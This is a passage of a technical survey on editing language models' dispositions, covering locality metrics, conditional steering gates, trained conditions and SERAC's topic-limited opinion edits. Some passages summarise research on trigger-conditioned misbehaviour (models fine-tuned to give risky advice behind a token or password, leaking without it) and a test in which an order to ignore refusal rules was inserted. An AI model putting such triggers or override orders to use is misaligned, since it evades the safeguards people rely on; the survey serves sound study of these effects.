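# Restricting a language model's disposition edits to one context in order to restore a locality target

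## Model edits, locality and the missing out-of-scope set

Model editing means changing how a trained language model responds to some inputs while leaving its other responses alone. Developers use it because retraining a large model is expensive and facts change after the training data end. Most of the research concerns factual edits, such as updating the name of the person who holds an office. A smaller body of work applies similar methods to a model's manner and values, for instance to make it more agreeable or less quick to refuse. In both cases, researchers judge an edit partly by its locality, meaning how well it leaves other responses unchanged. Locality is easy to test when the edit changes a fact, but for a trait or a value it is hard to say what the test should contain. One possible solution is to confine the edit to a single kind of input.

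### Editing a fact

"Who is the president of Mexico?" is an example question from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026). A model whose training data end in early 2024 will name Andrés Manuel López Obrador, and an edit should make it answer "Claudia Sheinbaum". In *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object.

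A good edit also changes the model's answers to related questions. After an edit that makes Claudia Sheinbaum the president of Mexico, "Who leads Mexico's government?" should get her name, and "Which country is Claudia Sheinbaum president of?" should get the answer Mexico. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. All other inputs are out of scope, including some that closely resemble in-scope ones. For example, after an edit about how the navy classified the USS Lawrence, a nearly identical question about the USS Sumner should still get its old answer.

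Three scores follow from this division. Reliability is the share of edited prompts on which the model gives the new answer, and generalisation is the same share over rephrasings of those prompts. Locality concerns the out-of-scope inputs. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, define it as the rate at which the edited model's predictions match the original's, a definition that *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) still follows. With f for the original model, fₑ for the edited one and O for a sample of out-of-scope inputs:

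Locality = (number of inputs x in O for which fₑ(x) = f(x)) ÷ (number of inputs in O)

Suppose O holds ten questions close to the Mexican edit: the presidents of Brazil, Colombia, Argentina and Chile, the prime ministers of Canada and Spain, and Mexico's capital, currency, largest city and longest river. The edited model answers nine of the ten as before but now names Sheinbaum as president of Colombia, so locality is 0.9. The score compares the edited model's answers with the original model's, not with the correct ones. If the original model named the wrong president of Chile and the edited model gives the same wrong name, that answer counts as a success.

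Edits are scored on locality as well as reliability and generalisation because an edit can do everything its author wanted and still badly damage the model's behaviour elsewhere. Yao and colleagues retrained selected layers of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. The result scored 99.90 percent on reliability and 97.53 percent on generalisation, but only 1.02 percent on locality.

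The scheme is still in use: *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls success rate, generality and locality "three standard metrics" and uses them to score runs of 10,000 successive edits. The paper also shows that a model can keep its score on a general exam while its locality is very low, which bears on the practice, discussed again below, of using such exams in place of a locality test. With the paper's method, Qwen3-8B scored 72.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, after 1,000 CounterFact edits and 70.5 percent after 10,000, while its locality was 11.3 percent and then 8.8 percent.

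### Ways to change a model, and a way to compare two

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a fairly small set of new examples. It changes the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, and can alter habits as well as facts. The ordinary procedure includes nothing to preserve the model's behavior outside those examples, unless the developer adds other examples or a penalty for that purpose.

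Steering leaves the weights as they are and intervenes while the model runs. For every token (a word or a piece of one), each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Steering adds a fixed list of the same length, the steering vector. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, write the operation as

h′ = h + αv

where h is the hidden state, v the steering vector and α a number that sets the strength of the push. One common way to obtain v, say for answers full of emojis, is to run the model on texts that go with emoji-heavy answers and on matched texts that do not, average the hidden states of each group, and subtract one average from the other. The choice of text matters a good deal. Ye and colleagues kept the injection procedure fixed and changed only where they read the hidden states. Steering succeeded 47.6 percent of the time,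 on average, when they took the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour, and 19.8 percent of the time when they averaged over a finished answer that displayed it.

The formula has no term for the subject of the input, so steering in its basic form shifts the model's activations in the same way whatever the user has asked. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) apply it this way in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, at every position of every prompt and answer.

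The last tool is a measurement. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) expresses how far one such distribution lies from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The sum runs over all tokens y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, but it is not a true distance because swapping P and Q can change the result. If the original model puts 0.9 on "yes" and 0.1 on "no", and the edited model puts 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). Both models still favour "yes", so comparing only their top answers would show no change.

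In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) use this quantity during fine-tuning to penalize changes that the edit does not need. They made 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct and then measured the divergence from the original model on unrelated prompts, at the answer positions. The divergence was 10.1 for a strong fine-tuning baseline and 1.1 for their own method. The baseline scored 1.87 percent on locality and their method scored 44.75 percent, so the two measures ranked the methods in the same order. Even with their method, most of the neighbouring answers failed the locality test.

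### An edit to a disposition

A disposition is a standing tendency of a model, such as a trait, a value or a refusal habit, that can show in its answers to many different inputs. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word slightly more narrowly, for the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts. A disposition edit is a deliberate change to such a tendency. A developer can make one by changing weights, changing activations (hidden states, as in steering), or routing inputs to a different component.

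It is debatable how far models have dispositions at all. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) reasonably holds that a measured profile describes a model only to the extent that it reproduces itself across items, framings and tasks. Some evidence suggests that models partly meet this standard. *EigenBench* (2025) crossed five models with five prompted personas and scored all twenty-five combinations on how far the models' judgments favoured them. The persona accounted for 79 percent of the variance and the underlying model for 21 percent. So something about the model persists across prompts, although a prompt can easily outweigh it.

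The standard for calling a tendency a disposition creates a problem for locality. A tendency counts as a disposition if it appears across dissimilar inputs, so an edit to it should appear across them too.

Suppose a developer edits a model to be more candid. A patient asks it whether a lump sounds worrying, a programmer asks it to review a function, and someone else asks it whether their sonnet is any good. The model could be blunt or hedge in each case, so if the edit works, all three answers should change. None of these questions can therefore test the candour edit's locality, though any of them would have been a good locality test for the edit about Mexico's president.

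*UniEdit* (2025) builds out-of-scope questions for a factual edit by varying the parts of its subject-relation-object triple. If the edit concerns Mexico's president, a question can keep the subject and change the relation (Mexico's currency), keep the relation and change the subject (Colombia's president), or change everything. "Be more candid" has no subject or relation to vary. Mitchell and colleagues had already conceded that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous, even for the edits they studied, and they dealt with this by supplying examples from inside and outside the scope. For factual edits, the doubt is mostly about borderline cases. But an edit for candour applies to almost every request where an honest answer might be unwelcome, and it is unclear where the developer would find out-of-scope examples.

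Some inputs leave no room for a disposition to affect the answer. The product of 17 and 23 is 391 however candid the model is, and a developer could collect thousands of such questions and report near-perfect agreement between the original and edited models. That would be a useful check for damage but a poor test of locality, because the edited behaviour could hardly have appeared in those answers. Published practice sometimes comes close to this. *PersonaEdit* (2026), which edits models to fit individual users, reports scores on six general benchmarks as its locality results, including MMLU and a test of grammatical judgment. Given the Qwen3-8B figures above, it is hard to take steady benchmark scores as evidence that an edit affected only its intended context.

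Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, observe that researchers have long treated locality as a goal when editing facts but have not systematically applied it to steering. They propose testing whether the model keeps its fluency and general abilities, whether it keeps behaviours closely related to the edited one, and whether it keeps those related behaviours under adversarial prompts. Their main example is an edit that stops a model from refusing harmless requests, where the related behaviour to protect is the refusal of harmful ones. This works well because harmful requests are a class of inputs that the edit was never supposed to affect. An edit to a model's candour has no such class until somebody specifies one.

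Another substitute is to look for unrelated behaviours instead of unrelated inputs. A good candour edit would then leave every other trait unchanged. Ong and colleagues measured this for 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. They used six sets of prompts, from coding and creative writing to emotional support, because a behaviour can only show where a prompt gives it an opportunity. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs they tested were coupled, meaning that steering one behaviour significantly shifted the other. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards disclosing uncertainty made answers less thorough. A developer should want to know about these side effects on other behaviours, but they do not help determine where the edited behaviour itself should have stayed the same.

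A locality condition can still be written for a disposition. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats the ethical conduct of AI agents as something to edit, and its formal objective requires the edited model to equal the original on every input outside the edited set. The paper also reports that edits could shift an agent's moral choices across diverse scenarios, and presents this as a capability of the technique. Under the formal objective, those wider shifts are failures of locality, but a developer who wanted a kinder agent in general would consider them successes. The experiment cannot settle which reading is right, because that depends on where the developer meant the change to apply.

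### Comparing two pieces of prose

The locality formula's second weakness is that it requires equal outputs, fₑ(x) = f(x). That is reasonable for a name or a date. But with the usual random sampling, a chat model asked twice for its opinion of the same sonnet will write two different paragraphs, so an unedited model compared with itself on such prompts would score close to zero.

Requiring exact wording causes problems even when testing facts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, point out that locality tests commonly compare the edited model with a fixed reference answer rather than with the original model's behaviour. They put 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, another standard dataset, to an unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct. Its answers agreed in substance with the reference on only about a third of the questions. Of those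 answers, about 0.5 percent matched the reference strictly, since a model that writes "MIT" fails when the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". The researchers recommend comparing the output distributions of the original and edited models directly, with KL divergence as the baseline measure.

A simpler way to measure a change in disposition is also available: counting how often the trait appears. Taubenfeld and colleagues sample 20 answers to each scenario and record the fraction that shows the trait. If a model was candid about a sonnet in 4 of 20 answers before an edit and in 15 of 20 after it, the model has changed on that input, regardless of how the answers were worded.

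Rates and divergences therefore largely handle the comparison, but they don't determine which inputs belong in the out-of-scope set O. A rise from 4 to 15 could be the intended effect of the edit or an unwanted side effect, and we can't tell which from any measure until someone specifies the inputs on which candour should rise. A developer might ask for more candour in code review and nowhere else. Medicine and poetry would then be out of scope by stipulation, which would give the edit a locality target, meaning a stated set of inputs on which behaviour should stay unchanged. Can a condition of this kind supply the set that the disposition lacks?

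## The argument that a condition restores the split

In principle, yes. Let C be the target class, meaning the class of inputs on which the developer wants the change, such as requests to review code. Write f for the original model, as before, and g for a model with the changed disposition. An ideal conditional edit combines them in a function with two pieces:

fₑ(x) = g(x) if x belongs to C

fₑ(x) = f(x) if x does not belong to C

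Inputs outside C are out of class, and on them the edited model should behave exactly like the original. The developer can draw the sample O from these inputs and test locality by comparing the two models' trait rates or output distributions on it. Mitchell and colleagues' editor has the same two-piece form, but a classifier's estimate of membership determines which piece applies.

Whether a real edit comes close to the ideal depends on four premises:

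1. The developer can specify C without mentioning the disposition.
2. The system can detect from the input whether it belongs to C.
3. Outside C, behaviour stays as it was.
4. Inside C, only the intended disposition changes.

Premise 1 rules out circular classes. If a developer asks for candour "wherever an honest answer might be unwelcome", the class includes nearly every input on which candour could make a difference. The remaining inputs are mostly arithmetic and questions about capital cities, which make a poor locality test. "Requests to review code" is a better class because someone with no view about candour could sort inputs by it. A simple check is to give two people the written definition and a few hundred inputs, and count how often they disagree.

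Premise 2 concerns detection. A user might ask for comments on a household budget full of spreadsheet formulas and get the bluntness meant for programmers. This is a false activation, where the edited behaviour appears on an input that resembles the target class but falls outside it. It also breaks premise 3, because an answer outside C has changed. Or a programmer might paste in a function with just "thoughts?" and get the old hedging, which is a missed activation.

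Premise 3 can also fail on inputs that don't resemble those in the class. If the model has become a little blunter about both sonnets and lumps, the edit has spread, making the edited behaviour more common on out-of-class inputs generally. False activation and spread are both forms of leakage, in which the edited behaviour appears where the developer did not ask for it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish misbehaviour that needs a cue from the training data, such as a mention of fish or a request for a Python string, from misbehaviour that needs no such cue.

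Premise 4 fails if the edit has a side effect on some other behaviour inside C. For example, candid code reviews might become less thorough. The condition does not prevent this. The original difficulty remains inside C, because candour can show in any code review and nothing specifies which reviews should stay the same.

### Gates and trained conditions

A developer can build the condition into the software around the edit or try to teach it to the model. The software version is a run-time gate, a detector that decides for each input or token whether the change applies. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, in effect add a switch s to the steering formula:

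h′ = h + s·αv

The switch is 1 if the model's hidden state passes a similarity test for the target class, and 0 otherwise. At 0 the formula returns h, and since the method doesn't change the weights, the original model runs.

This makes it possible to calculate the change outside C. Let D(x) be the amount of change on input x, for instance the share of answers that the edit alters. Averaging over out-of-class inputs,

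average D = P(open) × average D when open + P(closed) × average D when closed

With the gate closed the original model runs, so the last average is zero. That leaves

change outside C = chance that the gate opens there × average change when it opens

Suppose the gate opens on 2 percent of out-of-class inputs and the edit changes the answers to 60 percent of those. Out of 10,000 out-of-class questions, the gate opens on 200 and the edit changes 120 answers, or 1.2 percent of the total. The 60 percent has to be measured on those 200 questions rather than on the target class, because the edit may have a weaker or stronger effect on inputs that only resemble the class.

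The 2 percent depends heavily on which questions the tester asks. In a fact-checking task, the classifier that Mitchell and colleagues used correctly classified 99.3 percent of easy out-of-scope inputs but only 70.6 percent of hard ones. A gate with the latter accuracy would open on 29.4 percent of near misses, which are out-of-class test inputs chosen because they closely resemble the target class. If the edit still altered 60 percent of answers when the gate opened, it would change about 18 percent of answers on near misses.

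A trained condition has no separate detector. The developer might fine-tune the model on candid code reviews mixed with ordinary answers to everything else, and hope that it limits the added candor to code reviews. Models do learn such restrictions, sometimes when nobody wants them. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) use "conditionalization" for a learned trait that appears only when certain features of the context are present. They treat it as a confound in their experiments, but it is the result a developer wants from a conditional edit.

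But the changed weights now process every input, and there is no closed state in which the original model runs. The second term therefore stays in the sum:

change outside C = P(cue) × change with a cue + P(no cue) × change with no cue

Here a cue is anything in an out-of-class input that resembles the training context. If, as before, 2 percent of out-of-class inputs contain a cue and 60 percent of the answers to those inputs change, and 3 percent of answers also change without a cue, the total is 1.2 + 2.94, or about 4.1 percent. Most of these changes come from inputs that look nothing like the target class.

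Fine-tuning adjusts the model to fit its examples, and nothing in the procedure forces the second term to zero. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, give an idea of how large it can be. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing unsafe behaviour as belonging to conversations that contain an invented token. They then fine-tuned it to give risky advice, with the token in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). When tested without the token or anything like it, the model still gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with zero before the fine-tuning. The restriction did have an effect, since a model given the same fine-tuning without the documents gave risky advice 49 percent of the time.

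Developers can shrink the term with counterexamples. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used training data in which most answers showed an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, alongside a wanted one. They attached a prompt requesting the unwanted trait to those answers, so that the model would associate the trait with that prompt. They paired the clean answers, which were 5 percent of the total, with a variety of other prompts, and repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of the training run. In all six setups, the unwanted trait then appeared less often under prompts that did not request it. On average, it was still more common than in a model trained only on clean answers.

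Dividing inputs into those with a cue and those without is a simplification. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in Qwen2.5 models, the prompts most likely to bring back a suppressed behaviour were those that put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity of wording or meaning predicted the effect less well. The result is correlational and covers only two behaviours, but it suggests that the effect of a trained condition fades gradually, and that a developer can't tell from a prompt's text how strongly the condition will apply.

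### What to condition on

A gate can detect an exact token perfectly with a string search. This suits a developer whose own software writes the prompts, such as a code-review tool that adds a marker token to each request. It doesn't work for identifying worried patients, because they won't include such a token in their messages.

A token confines a behavior less precisely when it is a trained condition. O'Brien and colleagues' model gave risky advice 51 percent of the time when the system prompt mentioned "quarantine mode" without the invented token. Dymkiewicz and colleagues did better with a password, partly because they included wrong passwords among the counterexamples. They tested nine incorrect passwords and three altered versions of the correct one, and even the most effective produced much less of the unwanted trait than the correct password did.

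Formats, such as a request for the answer as a table, are also fairly easy to detect, but they seldom match what the developer cares about. They can also become conditions by accident. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues rewarded a model for giving risky advice and following precise formatting instructions in the same answer. After this training, adding similar instructions to a question made misaligned answers more likely, even without the token.

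Topic is probably the most useful condition, because products and professional duties tend to be organized by subject, though topics have unclear boundaries. A rule can apply to a topic or to everything outside it. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the model refuses anything about hate speech or adult content, and in another it refuses anything that is not about legal advice. Under the legal-advice rule, the target class is almost everything, and the locality target is only legal questions.

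Harm categories are topics that include a judgement. "Adult content" satisfies premise 1 well enough. "Harmful" alone is more doubtful when the disposition is refusal, because people often decide whether a request is harmful by asking whether the model ought to refuse it. What counts as harmful also varies with the setting. Lee and colleagues give the example of medical advice, which may be harmful in some places but is essential in a medical chatbot. They suggest splitting harm into narrower conditions joined by "or". That makes each condition clearer, but the gate then opens whenever any one detector does. Five detectors that each open on 2 percent of out-of-class inputs could together open on as many as 10 percent, which would raise the 1.2 percent in the earlier example to 6 percent.

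A condition on who is asking, such as franker answers for physicians, is as reliable as the login system that identifies the user. If the model has to work it out from the text, anybody can claim to be a physician. Models have trouble even with the simpler task of telling the developer's instructions from the user's. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to give the developer's instructions priority, then inserted an order to ignore the rules on when to refuse. The model refused 99.8 percent of requests when the order came from the user and 99.2 percent when it came from the developer, who was entitled to give it. Before the fine-tuning, the figures were 100 and 74 percent. The training had apparently taught the model to react to the wording of the order, largely regardless of its source.

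### Hard cases

If a developer limits a candour edit to medicine, it isn't obvious whether the edit should apply to "Can I sue the hospital that missed my fracture?", which is a legal question about a medical error. No detector can settle this until the developer defines the class of medical questions more precisely. A developer who wanted patients to hear frank clinical opinions could define it as questions whose answer needs medical judgement. That would include the fracture question, since a lawyer would first want to know whether a competent doctor would have seen the fracture. Defining the class as questions that mention a medical condition would include it too, along with a request to proofread a novel set in a hospital. The problem does not arise when the condition is a token or a login.

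When a conversation changes topic, it is unclear what counts as one input. Suppose a user asks about the dose of a painkiller and then wants a birthday poem for her sister. A gate that checks the whole conversation may stay open because the painkiller is still in the text. A gate that checks only the latest message will miss a follow-up like "and what if I double it?". Lee and colleagues' method adds the steering vector at every step after the condition is met, so if the exchange is handled as one continuous generation, the poem would also get the medical manner.

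An edit can affect later output even if its gate closes promptly. The original model writes the poem, but it is continuing a conversation that contains the edited model's blunt answers about painkillers, and it may copy their tone. The formula for gates still holds if we treat that conversation as a fixed input, but without the edit the user would have had a different conversation and perhaps a different poem.

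Exact-token triggers are the most vulnerable to documents that quote the trigger. If a user pastes in the tool's manual, which includes the marker as an example, a string search will match it and open the gate. The developer can avoid this by putting the marker in a part of the prompt that users cannot write to and deleting it from user input. Dymkiewicz and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, removing the password from unauthorised users' requests.

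Topic and harm detectors have a subtler version of the problem, because a text can repeat hateful words to object to them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to distinguish using such words from quoting them. It mistook quotation for use in 20 percent of replies to hate speech and 23 percent of replies to misinformation. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these rates may well overstate the problem for a current model, but many gates rely on much simpler detectors.

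### Objections

One objection is that candour confined to medicine is not the trait the developer set out to change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the example of someone who tells her friends the truth but consistently lies to her parents and teachers, whom we would hardly call honest. An edit limited to medicine might likewise seem to install a rule instead of a disposition.

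One reply comes from research on human personality. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) draw on a study in which children at a summer camp were observed for an average of 167 hours each. The observers recorded how each child behaved in five kinds of situation, such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. They then scored each child against the average for that situation. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the others when warned by an adult, but less so than average when another child approached in a friendly way. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child was friendly.

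When the researchers compared these patterns between one set of occasions and another, the average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression, though only 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. If aggression were only an overall level plus noise, its correlation should have been near zero. Mischel and Shoda conclude that stable patterns of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour" are part of what personality is. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) proposes studying language models in the same terms. A conditional edit would then change one such pattern in a model's profile. A pattern for medicine would be broad, covering questions as different as those about a lump, a drug interaction and a failed diet.

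The reply has limits, since the if-then model does not by itself show whether people's traits are broad or narrow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) notes. The philosopher John Doris argues for narrow traits, such as being courageous while sailing in rough weather with friends. Webber (2007), in *Character, global and local*, answers that such traits multiply endlessly as one adds details of the situation. He prefers to treat a trait as an inner inclination that other inclinations can outweigh, so a compassionate person in a hurry may walk past someone in need and still have felt inclined to help. A gated model fits that picture badly, because closing the gate removes the added candour instead of leaving it in place for tact to outweigh.

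Mischel and Shoda warn against classifying situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking, because patterns found there may not carry over to other settings. They recommend using features that matter to the person, such as being criticised. Medicine is closer to the kind of category they warn against. A class like "the user has shared their own work and wants an opinion" might capture candour better, and it satisfies premise 1, but it would probably be harder to detect than a topic. On balance, the objection seems right if the developer wanted an honest model, and such a developer should not report that a medical candour edit produced one. The objection matters little if the aim was franker medical answers.

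The other objection is that a condition makes locality easy by definition. A gate that never opens has perfect locality, and so does a gate in front of an edit that does nothing. In a similar case from Mitchell and colleagues' test of opinion edits, one baseline used a classifier to find the relevant edit and then added it to the unchanged model's prompt. Its answers on other topics did not change, but it scored only 0.506 out of 1 for expressing the requested opinion, about chance level.

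A developer can also get a good score by defining the class C broadly. If C is everything except arithmetic, the locality test consists of sums, which candour cannot affect. So a locality score for a conditional edit means little unless the developer also reports how often the edit works inside C, and unless the disposition could show up in responses to the inputs outside C. When both requirements are met, the definition of C no longer guarantees a good score. The developer still chooses which inputs should stay the same, but needs an experiment to find out whether they do.

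## Opinion and judgement edits limited to a topic

In the earliest such experiments, in 2022, Mitchell and colleagues changed a chatbot's opinion of one topic at a time and measured whether its conversation about other topics stayed the same. The target class was the set of inputs about that topic. An opinion about bananas, for example, is a very small disposition, if it is one at all. But the chatbot expresses it in free conversation, so the researchers needed a way to compare prose as well as a way to detect inputs in the target class.

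### A classifier in front of two models

Their method, SERAC, leaves the original model untouched and adds an edit memory, a scope classifier and a counterfactual model.

The edit memory stores edits as text, such as "Topic: bananas. Sentiment: negative". Each new edit takes up about three kilobytes and requires no training. The scope classifier takes one stored edit and the user's input and estimates the probability that the edit applies. The counterfactual model is a separate language model that takes the same pair and generates an answer consistent with the edit.

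When an input x arrives, the classifier scores it against every edit in the memory. Let z be the edit with the highest score and β that score. Then

output = original model's answer to x, if β < 0.5

output = counterfactual model's answer to x and z, if β ≥ 0.5

Suppose the memory holds one edit about bananas and another about vaccines. For the question "What do you think of bananas?", the classifier might score them 0.97 and 0.02, so the counterfactual model answers, with the banana edit included in its input. For a question about Spiderman, the scores might be 0.03 and 0.01, so the original model answers. The counterfactual model receives only one edit at a time, which limits interference between edits.

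Mitchell and colleagues train the two added networks separately, on a set of edits that each come with examples from inside and outside their scope. The classifier learns to output 1 for the inside examples and 0 for the outside ones, so where it places the limits of an edit depends on which outside examples were in its training data. The counterfactual model trains only on inside examples. It is therefore not trained to answer questions that the edit does not concern, which matters when the classifier makes a mistake.

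### Bananas and vaccines

The opinion task, ConvSent, has 15,989 topics, of which 15,000 are named entities from a question-answering dataset and 989 are phrases from GPT-3, such as "ghost hunting". BlenderBot, a chatbot with three billion parameters, wrote positive and negative opinions on each topic, and a classifier checked the sentiment of each opinion. The model to be edited was a version of BlenderBot with 90 million parameters. The researchers kept some topics out of training, so the editor had to handle topics that were not in its training data.

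Before the edit, the small model's replies expressed love for bananas. Afterwards, they described bananas as too sweet or claimed an allergy. Its replies about vaccines were mostly hostile before a positive edit and approving after it. Several of the edited replies also asked whether the user had a positive or negative opinion, apparently echoing the wording of the edit. This is a minor side effect inside the target class, and neither of the task's two scores would detect it.

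Both scores are based on probabilities. Let l⁺ be the average log-probability per token that the edited model gives to prewritten replies with the requested sentiment, l⁻ the same average for replies with the opposite sentiment, and l₀⁺ the original model's average for the requested replies. Then

edit success = σ(l⁺ − l⁻) × min(1, exp(l⁺ − l₀⁺))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which is 0.5 when t is zero and approaches 1 as t grows. The first factor asks whether the model prefers the requested sentiment. The second lowers the score if the edit has made sensible replies on the topic less likely than before. With l⁺ = −2 and l⁻ = −4, the first factor is 0.88. If the original model gave the requested replies −2.5, the second factor is 1 and success is 0.88. If it gave them −1.5, the second factor is 0.61 and success drops to 0.53.

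For locality, the researchers replaced the usual exact-match test with the KL divergence introduced earlier:

drawdown = average of D(P_original ‖ P_edited) over out-of-scope prompts

SERAC scored 0.991 on edit success with a drawdown of 0. MEND, which uses a trained network to turn each edit into a small change to the model's weights, scored 0.494 with a drawdown of 2.149. A model with no preference between the two sentiments scores at most 0.5, so MEND in effect failed to change the opinion and disturbed the model's other behaviour. The prompt-based baseline from the last section used the same classifier as SERAC and also had zero drawdown, but its edit success stayed at chance. The classifier therefore accounts for SERAC's locality, and the counterfactual model accounts for the change of opinion.

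Zero drawdown is limited evidence of precise scoping, because the out-of-scope prompts were questions about other topics. With almost 16,000 to choose from, a random one is rarely close to the edit. One example in the paper pairs an edit about singing in the shower with a question about the end of *Game of Thrones*. The task includes no deliberate near misses, such as questions about banana bread, plantains or whether dogs can eat bananas for an edit about bananas. A classifier that only looked for the word "bananas" would probably have passed.

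The success score should also be read with some caution. A score of 0.991 requires a gap of about 4.7 between l⁺ and l⁻, which means a typical token in a wanted reply is about 110 times as probable as one in an unwanted reply. The editor's training explicitly lowered the probability of replies with the wrong sentiment, so the score partly measures what the training optimised. It doesn't directly measure whether the edited model writes good sentences.

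### What near misses do to the classifier

Mitchell and colleagues did use near misses in their factual tasks. For the QA-hard question-answering set, they ranked other questions by similarity to the edited one, skipped the closest fifty in case those were rephrasings, and sampled from the next fifty. The classifier was right on 96.7 percent of these, compared with 99.6 percent of easy out-of-scope questions. In fact-checking, where it scored only the 70.6 percent mentioned earlier, the near misses could be very close to the edit. One edit concerned how many American football teams had reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018, and its near miss was the same kind of claim about 1995 to 2017.

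The problem arises partly because ConvSent uses the version of the classifier that needs less compute, which converts the edit and the input into separate lists of numbers and measures the distance between them. This can easily miss small differences in a date or quantity. On fact-checking, 24.7 percent of out-of-scope answers changed with this version, compared with 7.4 percent with a version that reads both texts together.

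These experiments also allow a rough check of the last section's formula for gates. On QA-hard the gate opened on 3.3 percent of near misses. The counterfactual model answered only 4.2 percent of near misses correctly, so a wrongly opened gate almost always produced a wrong answer. Multiplying 3.3 percent by 0.958, the share answered wrongly, gives about 3.2 percent, which is close to the measured drawdown of 2.8 percent. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a wrong answer need not be a changed one. Missed activations were more common, with the classifier failing to recognise 14.5 percent of hard in-scope questions, which included questions about a logical consequence of the edit.

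A later test used near misses of another kind and found a much larger weakness. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, started from CounterFact, whose out-of-scope questions replace the edited subject with a similar one. They added questions that keep the subject and ask something else about it. Suppose an edit says that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English. A neighbour-subject question might ask for another actress's mother tongue, and a same-subject question might ask where Darrieux was born. Neither answer should change. After 1,024 edits, the methods preserved the original behaviour on these shares of questions:

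| Method | Neighbouring subject | Same subject |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 89.3% | 33.1% |
| SERAC, with similar-looking negatives added in training | 89.4% | 63.4% |
| EREN | 97.0% | 95.9% |

EREN, Chen and colleagues' own method, stores edits as sentences, retrieves the five closest to the question, and asks an instruction-following language model to answer from them or reply "unanswerable". If it replies "unanswerable", the model answers again without the stored sentences. The model itself thus decides whether to use the edits. Making that decision separately seems to be essential, because the same model preserved only 13.7 and 25.1 percent of its behaviour when it had to answer in one step.

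Chen and colleagues think that SERAC's classifier relied too heavily on the subject. This is plausible because the training examples outside an edit's scope were mostly about unrelated subjects, so the classifier could identify them by subject alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SERAC, since the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another without further tuning. Still, the added negatives nearly doubled its same-subject score, while edit success fell only from 96.9 to 93.9 percent.

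Even deciding which questions count as near misses was difficult. In a sample the researchers inspected before filtering, 36.9 percent of the questions labeled out of scope had the wrong label. One was about what language Danielle Darrieux speaks, which an edit to her mother tongue should affect.

All of these near-miss results come from edits to facts. ConvSent has no corresponding figures, so we do not know how often an edit that makes SERAC negative about bananas would also make it negative about banana bread. How the factual results apply to dispositions depends on how the developer defines the class. If the class is everything about bananas, a classifier that responds to the subject is working correctly. If the class is requests for an opinion about bananas, a question about their potassium content is a same-subject near miss, and the classifier may well apply the edit anyway. Most useful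 conditional edits probably target a type of request within a subject. For example, a developer who wants candid code reviews doesn't want the same manner when a beginner asks how to install Python, although both conversations are about programming.

The harm from a false activation also depends on which model then answers. In SERAC, it is a separate and often smaller model. Chen and colleagues point out that such a model can't reproduce the original's answer even if the retrieved edit is irrelevant, because it lacks the original's knowledge. A user who triggers it by accident may get a worse answer as well as an unwanted opinion.

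### Opinion edits without a gate

A developer could skip the classifier and write the opinion into the model's weights, but two recent experiments give little reason to expect an edit about one topic to affect only that topic.

Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, edited the documented positions of American public figures. These are still facts about people, but the locality test, unlike ConvSent's, includes closely related questions about the same figure's view on another issue and another figure's view on the same issue. Answers score 2 if they state the real position with consistent evidence, 1 if they state it without such evidence, and 0 if they don't clearly state it. Unedited Llama 3.1 averaged 1.73 on the same-figure questions and 1.74 on the same-issue ones.

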